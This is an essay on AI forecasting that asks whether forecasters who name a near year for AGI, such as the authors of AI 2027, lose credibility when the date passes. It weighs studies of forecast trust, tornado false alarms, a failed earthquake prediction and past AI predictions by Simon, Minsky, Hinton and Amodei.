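A forecast that expected progress too soon looks less embarrassing beside other people's forecasts, most of which underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and Todd thinks a listener would have done well to read their "six months" as six to 18 months.

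He also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of the five forecasts he had settled by October, three fell within his stated intervals and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

Todd's most striking example is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. If it holds up, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late, and Todd's own forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.86, worse than the confident forecaster's 0.81 for a missed 2027.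 But nobody will write that Todd or the researchers missed their date, because no deadline expired.

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but this isn't really independent support, because he relies on the authors' own figure of 70–90%. He also adds a comparison that favors them less clearly. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, so even this aggressive forecast was too low on revenue.

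A review by the research organization Epoch AI covers a narrower group, 421 people who made forecasts for 2025 in an online survey. Epoch wrote it with the survey's organizers and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, so this review isn't independent either. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The group's median forecasts were fairly accurate on technical tests and much less accurate on revenue and public opinion.

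| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
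| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These results look better than those Todd describes, probably because the survey mostly attracted people who already expected rapid progress. The survey also ended before the fast gains of 2026.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still predict human-level machines decades apart, because they disagree about how much those scores show. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree in this way, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which of them has the better date.

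## Whether a missed date discredits the forecaster

If 2027 ends without AGI, people may stop listening to the forecasters who named that year, and they may still not be listening when the danger arrives. This is the crying-wolf argument against naming a near year. It has five premises:

1. People tie the warning to a particular year.
2. The year passes without the event.
3. People trust the forecaster less as a result.
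4. Their distrust spreads to the warning itself, and to other people who give it.
5. By then the danger is closer than it was when the forecaster first spoke.

In January 2026, many journalists wrote headlines that tied *AI 2027* to its title year, but nobody can know before 2028 whether that year will pass without AGI. People lose little by ignoring a warning about advanced AI if it isn't dangerous, but if it is, the danger gets closer as time passes, whether or not anyone misses a date. So the argument mostly depends on how much trust a missed date destroys and how widely the distrust spreads.

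### The worry in 2023

People who worked on AI risk were already making this argument in 2023. Many of the best-known AI scientists and chief executives had just endorsed warnings about human extinction, and political leaders had promised to look into the risk. Some who shared the concern thought the warnings had succeeded too early, because they expected dangerous systems to be more than ten years away.

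They imagined how the warnings would look in 2028. AI would have brought large benefits, along with the everyday harms that AI ethics researchers had predicted, but nothing close to extinction. People would remember 2023 the way many remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the world running out of resources, and politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would be embarrassed. Yet the most dangerous period would be just beginning, and leaders would be harder to persuade than the first time.

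The main reply was that even slow progress would be visible. If the dangerous systems were twenty or thirty years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would look back on the warnings as foolish. Those who had raised the worry accepted this as a strong objection. Others doubted it, because people who use helpful and apparently harmless AI every day may become less willing to believe in the danger, and may accuse those who warned them of holding back something wonderful.

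Events so far support the reply. In September 2026, more than three years after the first wave of warnings, Hinton still had an audience in the Senate. But AI progressed quickly in those years, and the worry was about what would happen if it didn't. There was a small example in the summer of 2025, when one disappointing product launch was enough for a White House adviser to declare the idea of imminent AGI refuted.

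People can also decide that a warning has failed even when no date has passed. Kevin Roose, the reporter who first covered *AI 2027*, has argued that AI safety advocates already have a crying-wolf problem, because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans was 5 to 20 years away. Critics soon accused him of raising a false alarm, although that range runs until 2043. If this is common, avoiding a near year will protect forecasters less than they expect.

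### Trust in a forecaster who was wrong

Psychologists have tested the loss of trust in experiments about stocks and natural disasters rather than AI. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 Americans and Canadians, and then another 601, to imagine consulting a financial advisor who told them that a stock was "likely" or "unlikely" to rise substantially over the next year, or gave the chance as a number. Participants imagined acting on the forecast, then learned whether it had made them richer or poorer. They rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the advisor deserved, and how much they would trust the advisor in future.

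Advisors who turned out wrong scored about three points lower than those who turned out right, on a combined scale ten points wide. That is a large difference for a single forecast. But participants knew almost nothing else about the advisor, so one miss would probably do less damage to a forecaster with a known record.

The case most like a missed date is an advisor who said a stock would probably rise, after which it fell. Whether the advisor had said "likely" or given a 70–75% chance made no clear difference to their credibility. An earlier study, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, had also found that numbers protect a forecaster better than words after a wrong forecast, but only when the stated probability was low. The AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If it doesn't, having given a percentage may not do much to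 protect the group's credibility.

Unusually, advisors in the first experiment who gave the stock about a 20% chance of rising had much the same credibility whether it rose or fell. Collins and Mandel think that people hear "unlikely" as advice not to buy but hear no clear advice in "a 20% chance", so participants had less reason to blame or credit the advisor.

This looks encouraging for someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027. But Collins and Mandel's participants saw the probability, and the public may hear only the year. If people overestimate the probability of a modal year, as participants did with the most likely cost in Teigen's highway study, they will judge the forecaster as though the stated chance had been high. A median year means a 50% chance that AGI arrives by then, and Collins and Mandel didn't test that probability.

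In their results, credibility depended mainly on whether the forecast had seemed to recommend something and whether that advice had worked out. Once they accounted for this, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome explained almost none of the remaining differences in credibility. Many forecasters who name a near year want governments or companies to act. If the public hears "slow down now" and later decides that slowing down was a waste, having given a reasonable probability may do little to protect the forecaster's credibility.

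Collins and Mandel measured credibility only after the outcome, so they compared advisors who were right with advisors who were wrong and did not measure a fall in trust. Jenkins, Harris and Lark did measure one in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, which reports three experiments with 291, 243 and 246 participants. Participants rated an expert's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, before and after the outcome. In the first experiment, a volcanologist thought lava was unlikely to flow 3.5 km, or put the chance at 20%, and the lava then went further. The other two used floods and forest fires.

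The experts lost credibility however they had expressed the forecast, but they lost the most after saying "unlikely" and the least after giving only a number. Saying "unlikely (20% likelihood)" hurt their credibility clearly more than giving the number alone, while a range such as 10–30% hurt it about as much as a single figure. In the third experiment, participants who were weaker with numbers lowered their ratings by about 0.6 points in the flood story and 1.1 points in the fire story.

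These experts thought a disaster improbable and it happened, whereas a forecaster who misses an AI date warned of a disaster that didn't happen by then. The experiments are still useful because they measured trust in the expert separately from concern about the hazard. After the flood or fire, participants trusted the expert less but were willing to pay more for home insurance. However, the disaster itself gave them a reason to worry more, and 2027 ending without one wouldn't give anyone such a reason.

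Neither team let the forecaster revise the forecast before the outcome was known, though AI forecasters revise theirs all the time. By the end of 2027, Kokotajlo will have published many revisions. An audience might give him credit for keeping it informed, or might see each new date as an attempt to avoid being held to the old one.

### False tornado alarms

A forecaster's lost credibility does limited harm if people still respond to the next warning. Researchers have closely studied whether people keep responding to tornado warnings, because about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

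Some of the strongest evidence for a crying-wolf effect comes from tornado deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 onward killed and injured more people in parts of the country where false alarms were more common, even after accounting for tornado strength and warning time. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the increase at 29–40%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* gives the familiar explanation that residents who hear repeated false alarms are less inclined to heed a real one.

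But Simmons and Sutter acknowledged that casualty figures can't show whether anyone ignored a warning. So Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings, within a month of each event, and asked what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were.

Those two results are hard to reconcile with the fable, in which the villagers stop coming because they remember the earlier false alarms. These residents didn't seem to know how many false alarms there had been. Perhaps they had learned from them without counting them. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from other counties in some way the survey didn't measure.

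Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect on behavior. They ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where false tornado alarms were even more common than nationally. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning of the previous five years had been false. Neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and participants thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

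People who thought false alarms were more common were actually more likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves, and so were people who thought the warnings were more accurate. A simple explanation is that people who worry about tornadoes pay more attention to warnings, so they act on more of them and also remember more false alarms. False alarms themselves seem unlikely to make people more careful.

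Other studies are just as divided. Lim and colleagues cite one in which false alarms lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their willingness to respond to a future tornado. They cite another in which fewer false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed winter weather warnings. Trainor and colleagues report that much of the older research on hurricanes and floods found no crying-wolf effect either.

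The evidence suggests that false alarms sometimes weaken people's response to later warnings, but that people can tolerate a surprising number of them. If years of mostly false warnings don't reliably stop people from taking shelter, one missed year is unlikely to end all interest in AI risk. But this evidence concerns repeated warnings from one agency, so it doesn't show whether people who lose faith in one forecaster also stop believing a different one.

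### Iben Browning's earthquake

A closer parallel is a missed date from outside AI. Iben Browning, a business consultant whom the Encyclopedia of Arkansas calls a retired climatologist, gave a 50-50 chance of a major earthquake in the New Madrid seismic zone, in the central United States, on December 3, 1990. He based the date on the pull of the moon and the tides. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, by Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, reproduces a newspaper advertisement offering, for $99, a report and a video interview in which he spoke of the 50-50 chance.

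Residents of New Madrid bought emergency supplies and reinforced their windows, and the day passed quietly. Martello's *Seismologists Grumble About `Quack' Quake Predictions* opens with the great earthquake that Browning "had predicted" and the ground that "didn't even quiver". That opening omits his fifty-fifty odds, much as the headlines about *AI 2027* omitted Kokotajlo's median. Browning's forecast was bad because he had no sound reason to put the chance anywhere near 50%, but one quiet day was only weak evidence that the forecast was bad.

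The case also suggests that distrust of a forecaster might spread to others in the field. Seismologists had not made the forecast, yet Max Wyss, a geology professor, told Martello that they were "very angry with the news media". They had good reason, because the fault is real and people who had just prepared for an earthquake that didn't come might not distinguish between Browning and the scientists who study the fault.

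The Encyclopedia of Arkansas nonetheless credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. If that is right, his warning still had an effect after the date proved wrong, contrary to the crying-wolf argument. But someone can store emergency water for years because of Browning and still distrust the next person who names a day.

This offers AI forecasters only limited reassurance. Seismologists could keep explaining the danger after December 3 because most of them had never accepted the date. In 2028, the AI researchers best placed to do the same will be those who warned about AI without naming 2027, but only if the public can distinguish them from the researchers who named it.

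### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

People who worry about AI disagree about what they should conclude if 2027 passes quietly. *Consider chilling out in 2028* appeared in mid-2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many of them discuss the subject. It proposed that if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today", members should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Its author, who had been part of the forum's community since 2011, compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a stock if its price falls too far. Investors give such orders in advance because they may not think clearly later.

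The author's main criticism was that the predicted date always moves later. The author predicted that in 2028 people will say that timelines were a little longer than they thought but that AGI is just around the corner, and likened this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. The author's explanation was that some people may express an old distress as fear about the world, so the fear never goes away and they have to find new reasons for it. The author admitted that this would be hard to prove or disprove, and did not deny that AI is a real problem.

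The post also criticizes a strategy of frightening people into action, which the author thought the community had followed for about two decades. Fear makes sense in an immediate emergency, but it exhausts people when the danger develops slowly over many years. On this view, a missed date reduces public trust and also wears out the people who believed it.

#### Whether 2028 is a fair test

The most direct reply was that 2028 is the wrong year to check. One commenter thought that most people with short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so the proposal made no sense under "like 80% of the registered predictions". That figure was a rough impression, but the reasoning is sound, because a forecast with a median in the 2030s can't fail in 2028.

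The author answered, "I honestly didn't know that." Almost everything the author had heard was about AGI in the next few years. This is only one person's experience, but it supports the premise that audiences tie the warning to a near year. Someone with 14 years in the community had that impression, so casual readers are unlikely to know better.

Another commenter noted that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay series with short timelines, had their own websites and reached more ordinary people than other forecasts did. If 2028 looks much like 2025, the commenter argued, people who became worried through such works should relax and reconsider, because the process that brought those works to their attention will have favored bad predictions.

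The commenter who had defended the later dates largely agreed that coverage was biased toward short timelines, but thought some of the bias was justified because governments need to act now only if AI is coming soon. Still, this commenter expected many people to conclude that experts had confidently predicted a near date, and to hold it against those experts later. A third participant added that early dates spread because they are surprising, not because they matter more for policy, and that nothing guarantees they get the right amount of attention.

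One of the scenario's authors said in the discussion that he had really thought the timeline was that short. He now gave even odds by the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said a year earlier. He also pointed to the footnote about the authors' medians. That is a good defense of his honesty, but it doesn't help with people who never read the footnote.

#### Whether the date always recedes

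An honest forecaster's date will often move later, because the median shifts when time passes without the event. Someone who starts from the invented distribution and sees 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI will still expect it within three years, as the post predicted, and this needs no psychological explanation.

Readers can tell such a forecaster from one who will never give up by asking both beforehand what would change their minds. When the post's author asked this, one commenter expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by about 2030 if AI had not transformed the world by then, and suggested 2032 or 2034 as a better time to check. Another thought forecasters could push their dates back without waiting for 2030 if nobody in 2027 or 2028 was willing to start building training systems that use five gigawatts of power.

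Events since then count against the simplest version of the charge, that the date always recedes. Kokotajlo's date moved later until January 2026 and then moved earlier. The author could reply that the Shepard tone was about how dire people feel, and that a nearer date feels more dire. But if later and earlier dates both support the theory, the dates can't be used to test it.

Another reply was that when superintelligence arrives has little bearing on how dangerous it will be. If 2028 resembles 2025, people should expect superintelligence later, but they will have learned almost nothing about whether it will be safe. This is the best answer to anyone who treats a missed year as a refutation of AI risk in general. It is less useful with the public, because people who have just seen a forecast fail may not want to hear that the date was never the important part.

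The post's author thought most people can't do much with a 10% chance of disaster and treat it as either impossible or certain. The author therefore predicted that by 2028 the public would either have forgotten *AI 2027* or be using its failure to dismiss other warnings, including ones the experts consider more probable. Only the second outcome would be a case of crying wolf, since being forgotten would disappoint the scenario's authors but leave later forecasters free to try again.

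### How close the comparisons are

Tornado warnings and Browning's earthquake resemble a named year in different ways.

| | Tornado warning | Browning's date | A year such as 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people hear it | Repeatedly | One date | A few dates, with revisions |
| Whether people notice a miss | Often not, since nobody announces it | Yes | Yes, though they may dispute the milestone |
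| What it costs to respond | A short time in shelter | Supplies and some disruption | Possibly slowing a major industry |
| Whether people can see the danger coming | Sometimes | No | Partly, through new AI systems |
| The danger after a miss | Over, for that storm | Still there | Closer, if the forecasters are right |

Some of these differences make a named year riskier for a forecaster than a tornado warning. Everyone will notice when 2027 ends, and people will resent a false alarm more if they gave up something valuable because of it. A family loses very little by spending twenty minutes in the basement, so it can reasonably obey a warning that is usually wrong, but a government will want a more reliable forecast before it restrains its AI companies for years.

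Other differences favor the AI forecasters. A false tornado alarm leaves people with no evidence that the danger was real, but AI will probably have advanced by 2028 even if AGI has not arrived. People will also have had years to hear revised dates, while forecasters have little time to revise a tornado warning before the storm passes.

Experiments directly support the claim that a wrong forecast reduces trust, although they didn't test forecasts about AI or forecasts that name a year. The claim that people then ignore later warnings rests on an analogy with tornado warnings, where the results conflict. The idea that one forecaster's failure discredits others who never named the date has even less support. Browning's case makes it plausible, but the seismologists' anger doesn't show how much the public trusted them.

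Researchers could measure whether a missed date discredits the forecaster by surveying the public before and after the end of 2027. They could follow the approach of John Farley and his team, who, according to Menrva Books, surveyed the public before and after Browning's date. A grant summary on Grantome describes a series of such surveys in the St. Louis area and two smaller Missouri cities, running from six weeks before the date until more than two years after it. Surveys on AI should cover forecasters who named 2027 and, separately, scientists who warned of the danger without naming a year. The first survey must happen before 2027 ends, because people who know the outcome can't reliably report how much they trusted the forecast beforehand.

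## AI predictions whose dates have passed

Several famous AI predictions have already run past their dates, so it is possible to look at what became of the people who made them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, made the best known in a talk in November 1957, which he and his colleague Allen Newell published the next year. As quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), he offered four predictions "to be realized within the next ten years":

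- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon gave no probability for any of these, and he based them on how fast research was moving at the time.

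*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a RAND Corporation paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, traces how other people soon made the chess prediction sound nearly fulfilled. In 1958 Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw described their chess program as good in the opening, though they had not finished debugging it. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game, and another speaker said machines could already play a good game. In October 1960 Simon, Newell and Shaw's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

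There had been just as little progress on the theorem. A leading reviewer had praised a computer for finding a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and that the proof dated from about 300 AD. He hoped researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare Simon's predictions with the actual results.

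The strongest chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online catalogue of failed forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, almost thirty years after the predicted date. The psychology prediction was right about the direction of change but overstated its extent. Computer models did change how psychologists thought, but they had not taken over most of the discipline's theories by 1967.

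Simon never apologized for his four ten-year predictions. A year after Deep Blue's win, a professor asked him for the source of the one about chess, and *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) records his answer. He considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons, adding, "Some people never seem to learn." But every prediction included the ten-year limit, so he could claim success only by ignoring it.

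### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's other famous prediction was that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980. People often date it to 1965 instead.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage expects people to keep an advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. But Simon was talking about comparative advantage, the principle that people will do the jobs where machines' lead is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. The passage shows that Simon didn't expect mass unemployment by 1980, though many people would read the line that way on its own. He still made the claim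 about what machines would be able to do, and it was wrong.

### The quotation Minsky denied

In November 1970, Life magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In it, Marvin Minsky of MIT says "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being will exist in three to eight years. He says it will read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that within months of that its powers will be "incalculable". Other researchers thought this a little wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years". No such machine existed in 1978, when Minsky's range ended, or in 1985, when the 15 years were up.

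Minsky disputed the quotation at once. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI that describe Minsky's written denial, and Minsky said in an interview published in 1997 that Darrach, the journalist, had made the words up. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, also accused Darrach of inventing quotations and describing demonstrations that never happened. The article misspells Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

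That is good evidence that the article is unreliable, but it doesn't establish what Minsky said. Muehlhauser could not find the text of the denial. Minsky later recalled agreeing with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981. Minsky had also written in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, so he could plausibly have said something like the quotation, even if he didn't give those dates.

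Minsky's 1967 sentence would be fairer to hold against him, though a "generation" has no clear end date. Critics prefer the Life quotation, which gives numbers. Boys Who Cried AI lists it as a failed forecast due in 1978, without mentioning that Minsky denied it.

### Whether missed dates caused the funding cuts

In the usual story, AI researchers promised too much in the 1960s, failed to deliver, and lost their funding in the 1970s, in what people now call the first AI winter. The British part of the story is based on the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The Science Research Council, which funded British AI research, had asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review the field as an outsider, and he spent two months on the review.

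Lighthill divided the field into three parts: automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, mostly work on robots and general problem solving. He thought the first two had made respectable progress and the bridge had failed. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as it is given more knowledge. Because of it, methods that work on a toy problem fail on a real one. His chess example also shows, some years after the date had passed, how Simon's prediction turned out. After twenty-five years of work, the best programs played like experienced club amateurs, and masters beat them easily.

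Lighthill wrote that public claims about AI had gone further than most researchers' own expectations, and that the "lamentable failure" of those claims had added to the researchers' embarrassment. He thought some comparison of the field's results with its early promises was fair, because scientists were still making "wild predictions". Respected researchers had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought the failure of the old predictions was a reason to discount the new ones.

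Lighthill suggested that discouragement was deepest in robotics because researchers had voiced the greatest hopes there. If he was right, inflated predictions did some damage beyond that of the poor results themselves. But missed dates from the Life article can't have contributed to the discouragement he described, because he finished his survey in July 1972, before the earliest of them. Of the famous deadlines, only Simon's had passed by then.

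Besides Lighthill's verdict, cost was a factor. The Council was worried about the cost of a computer that researchers in Edinburgh wanted, and according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on work by the historian Jon Agar, the Council gave Lighthill quite a strong steer about what it expected him to find. In the volume the Council published with Lighthill's report, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the "bridge" was basic research with aims of its own. British confidence in AI still collapsed for almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

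The American funding cuts fit the usual story of missed predictions less well. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was in prospect. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, on which five agencies had spent at least $16 million. Researchers had felt that a working system was close, so overoptimism was part of the cause, but the committee was judging the translations rather than whether researchers had met a deadline. Money for neural networks dried up after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved mathematical limits on simple versions of them in 1969. The Mansfield Amendment also required the Defense Department's research agency to fund work with a military purpose instead of basic research.

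Some historians doubt that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh argues that the AI community grew steadily through the decade. According to TWiT's summary of his research, a few elite American laboratories lost easy government money, while membership and conference attendance rose. Nils Nilsson, who helped lead the Shakey project, dated the field's "boomtimes" to about 1975 to 1985. Haigh places the real winter after that, when a bubble burst in expert systems, which were programs that copied specialists' decisions in narrow fields. Muehlhauser found that the excitement about these systems had little to do with human-level AI.

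Missed predictions probably made it easier for Britain to cut AI research, while poor results and policy changes explain more of the cuts in the United States. Missed predictions and poor results are hard to separate completely, because results disappoint partly because they fall short of what someone promised. But it would be wrong to tell today's forecasters that a missed date once shut down the field.

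### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. It quotes him without his next remark, that it might take ten years, which would have moved the date from 2021 to 2026.

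The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Researchers expect the supply to keep growing until 2055 and the shortage of radiologists to persist. Following Hinton's advice would have made that shortage worse.

These figures are better evidence of whether the advice was good than of whether the forecast was right. AI Forecast Ledger would have counted the forecast as correct if demand for radiologists or their numbers had fallen, but Hinton had predicted that AI would outperform radiologists. AI could become better at reading scans while hospitals still needed more radiologists, because radiologists have other duties and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton relied on this distinction in 2025, when he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the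 timing but not the direction.

Hinton's response is more useful than Simon's because he admits an error and says what it was, though he is a little generous to himself. Nobody should stop training radiologists just because software is good at one of their tasks, so in 2016 he must have been thinking about the whole job as well.

People kept citing Hinton's forecast after it missed. AI Forecast Ledger took the quotation from a 2022 university article about a radiologist who helps doctors "see through the hype". But Hinton won his Nobel Prize in 2024, three years after the forecast's five-year deadline, and senators still wanted to hear his warnings in September 2026.

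### Amodei and 90% of code

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He gave no probability and did not say whose code he meant. The six months ended in September 2025.

Most listeners would have taken him to mean code in general. On that reading he was wrong, and AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed. (The site has AI models check its verdicts, so they are not the last word, but this one is not a close call.)

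His forecast came much closer at his own company. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If the share was still only a little over 80% fourteen months after he spoke, it had probably not reached 90% by September 2025, so even the narrow version of his forecast seems to have missed its date. But someone who dismissed the forecast and expected little change at Anthropic would have been much further off. The delay also fits Todd's rule of thumb that a company leader's "six months" means six to 18 months.

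Anthropic supplied this figure itself, and a share of merged code measures how much of the code Claude wrote more than how much of the work it did. Engineers may still decide what to build, check what Claude writes and throw some of it away. A company that sells a coding model is also likely to use it sooner and more heavily than a bank or a hospital would, so Anthropic's share is weak evidence of the share elsewhere. Amodei may have mistakenly generalized from the most enthusiastic users he knew.

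### Who was forgiven

| Forecast | Last date | What happened later | The speaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Turing Award, 1975 |
| Simon: any work | 1980 | Not yet | Still defending his 1957 predictions in 1998 |
| Minsky (disputed): average human intelligence | 1978 | People disagree about how close AI is | Major science prize, 2014 |
| Hinton: better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 with his hedge | More radiologists, and a shortage | Nobel Prize, 2024 |
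| Amodei: 90% of code | September 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 | Still runs Anthropic |

None of these four men clearly lost influence because of a missed date. Simon and Newell received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, eight years after their deadline. Their 1972 book on human problem solving was highly influential in psychology, according to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*. Minsky received his Turing Award in 1969, before the Life article, so it can't show that people forgave his forecast. But he collected another prize in Madrid in 2014, according to the BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018), which calls him one of the fathers of the field. It is too early to judge Amodei, and investors may care more about Anthropic's products than about his forecasts. Still, in late 2026 TechRadar was printing his words as its quote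 of the day.

Simon received his award 22 years before Deep Blue, so the later arrival of the event can't explain his case. A better explanation is that Simon, Minsky and Hinton had all done work their colleagues needed whether or not the dates were right. Those colleagues sometimes defended them. Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reproduced by Daily Papert, is a long attack on Dreyfus's competence, written partly to refute what Papert called "defamatory charges against Simon". Muehlhauser, reading the dispute fifty years later, thought Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI of the 1960s and that researchers had hardly answered him. Being right about the date did not win Dreyfus the field's respect at the time.

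But prizes are a poor measure of whether people believed a forecaster's next predicted date. The Nobel committee rewarded Hinton's research, and a senator could admire that research while ignoring his timelines. There are no surveys of how much people trusted Simon's predictions before and after 1967, so he may have lost credibility as a forecaster but not as a scientist.

There is better evidence that the missed forecasts changed what other experts were willing to say. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as possible within a few decades, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where senior researchers urged younger ones not to raise expectations too high. Some of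 this silence probably reflected sincere doubt, since many researchers had come to think the problem was harder. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% already put adult human-level intelligence more than fifty years away, and only 27% put it within twenty.

The idea behind a forecast can also remain in use after its date passes. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosive development in science" in 1978. By 1970 he was giving a date of about 1994, give or take ten years, for a similar forecast. Both dates passed, but the intelligence explosion he described is the central event of *AI 2027*.

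### A selected sample

Four famous men are a bad sample for estimating what happens to forecasters who miss a date. People still quote their predictions because the men remained important, so a forecaster whose missed date ended his career would be much less likely to appear on the list. The sample also overrepresents failed predictions, because critics have no reason to collect remarks like Claude Shannon's. Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

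Websites that track AI forecasts also have a selection problem. Of the five forecasts AI Forecast Ledger has settled, only one came true, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site aims to log the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

Larger collections of forecasts give a less dramatic picture. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) analyzes 69 resolved forecasting questions about AI, and mentions an earlier study of 64 that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias toward faster progress. Those questions had clear deadlines and numerical forecasts, which older predictions usually lack. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely stated how confident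 the forecaster was. This makes it hard to say whether Simon's generation was unusually overconfident or just made predictions that are easier to quote.

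## Whether and how to name a year

Critics could hold Herbert Simon to his chess prediction because he said it would come true within ten years. If he had said "eventually", he would have been right, but critics would have had no date by which to judge the prediction. Forecasters today face the same trade-off. Some have tried to avoid it by giving probabilities for several different years, or by presenting the year as a goal.

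### Naming the year

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a dated story for two main reasons. They found claims about the future "frustratingly vague", and hoped that "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" would let people check years later who had been right. They also found that writing out the whole story made them notice questions they had missed. They called predicting superhuman AI in 2027 an "impossible task", but thought it worth attempting for the same reason the US military games out a war over Taiwan.

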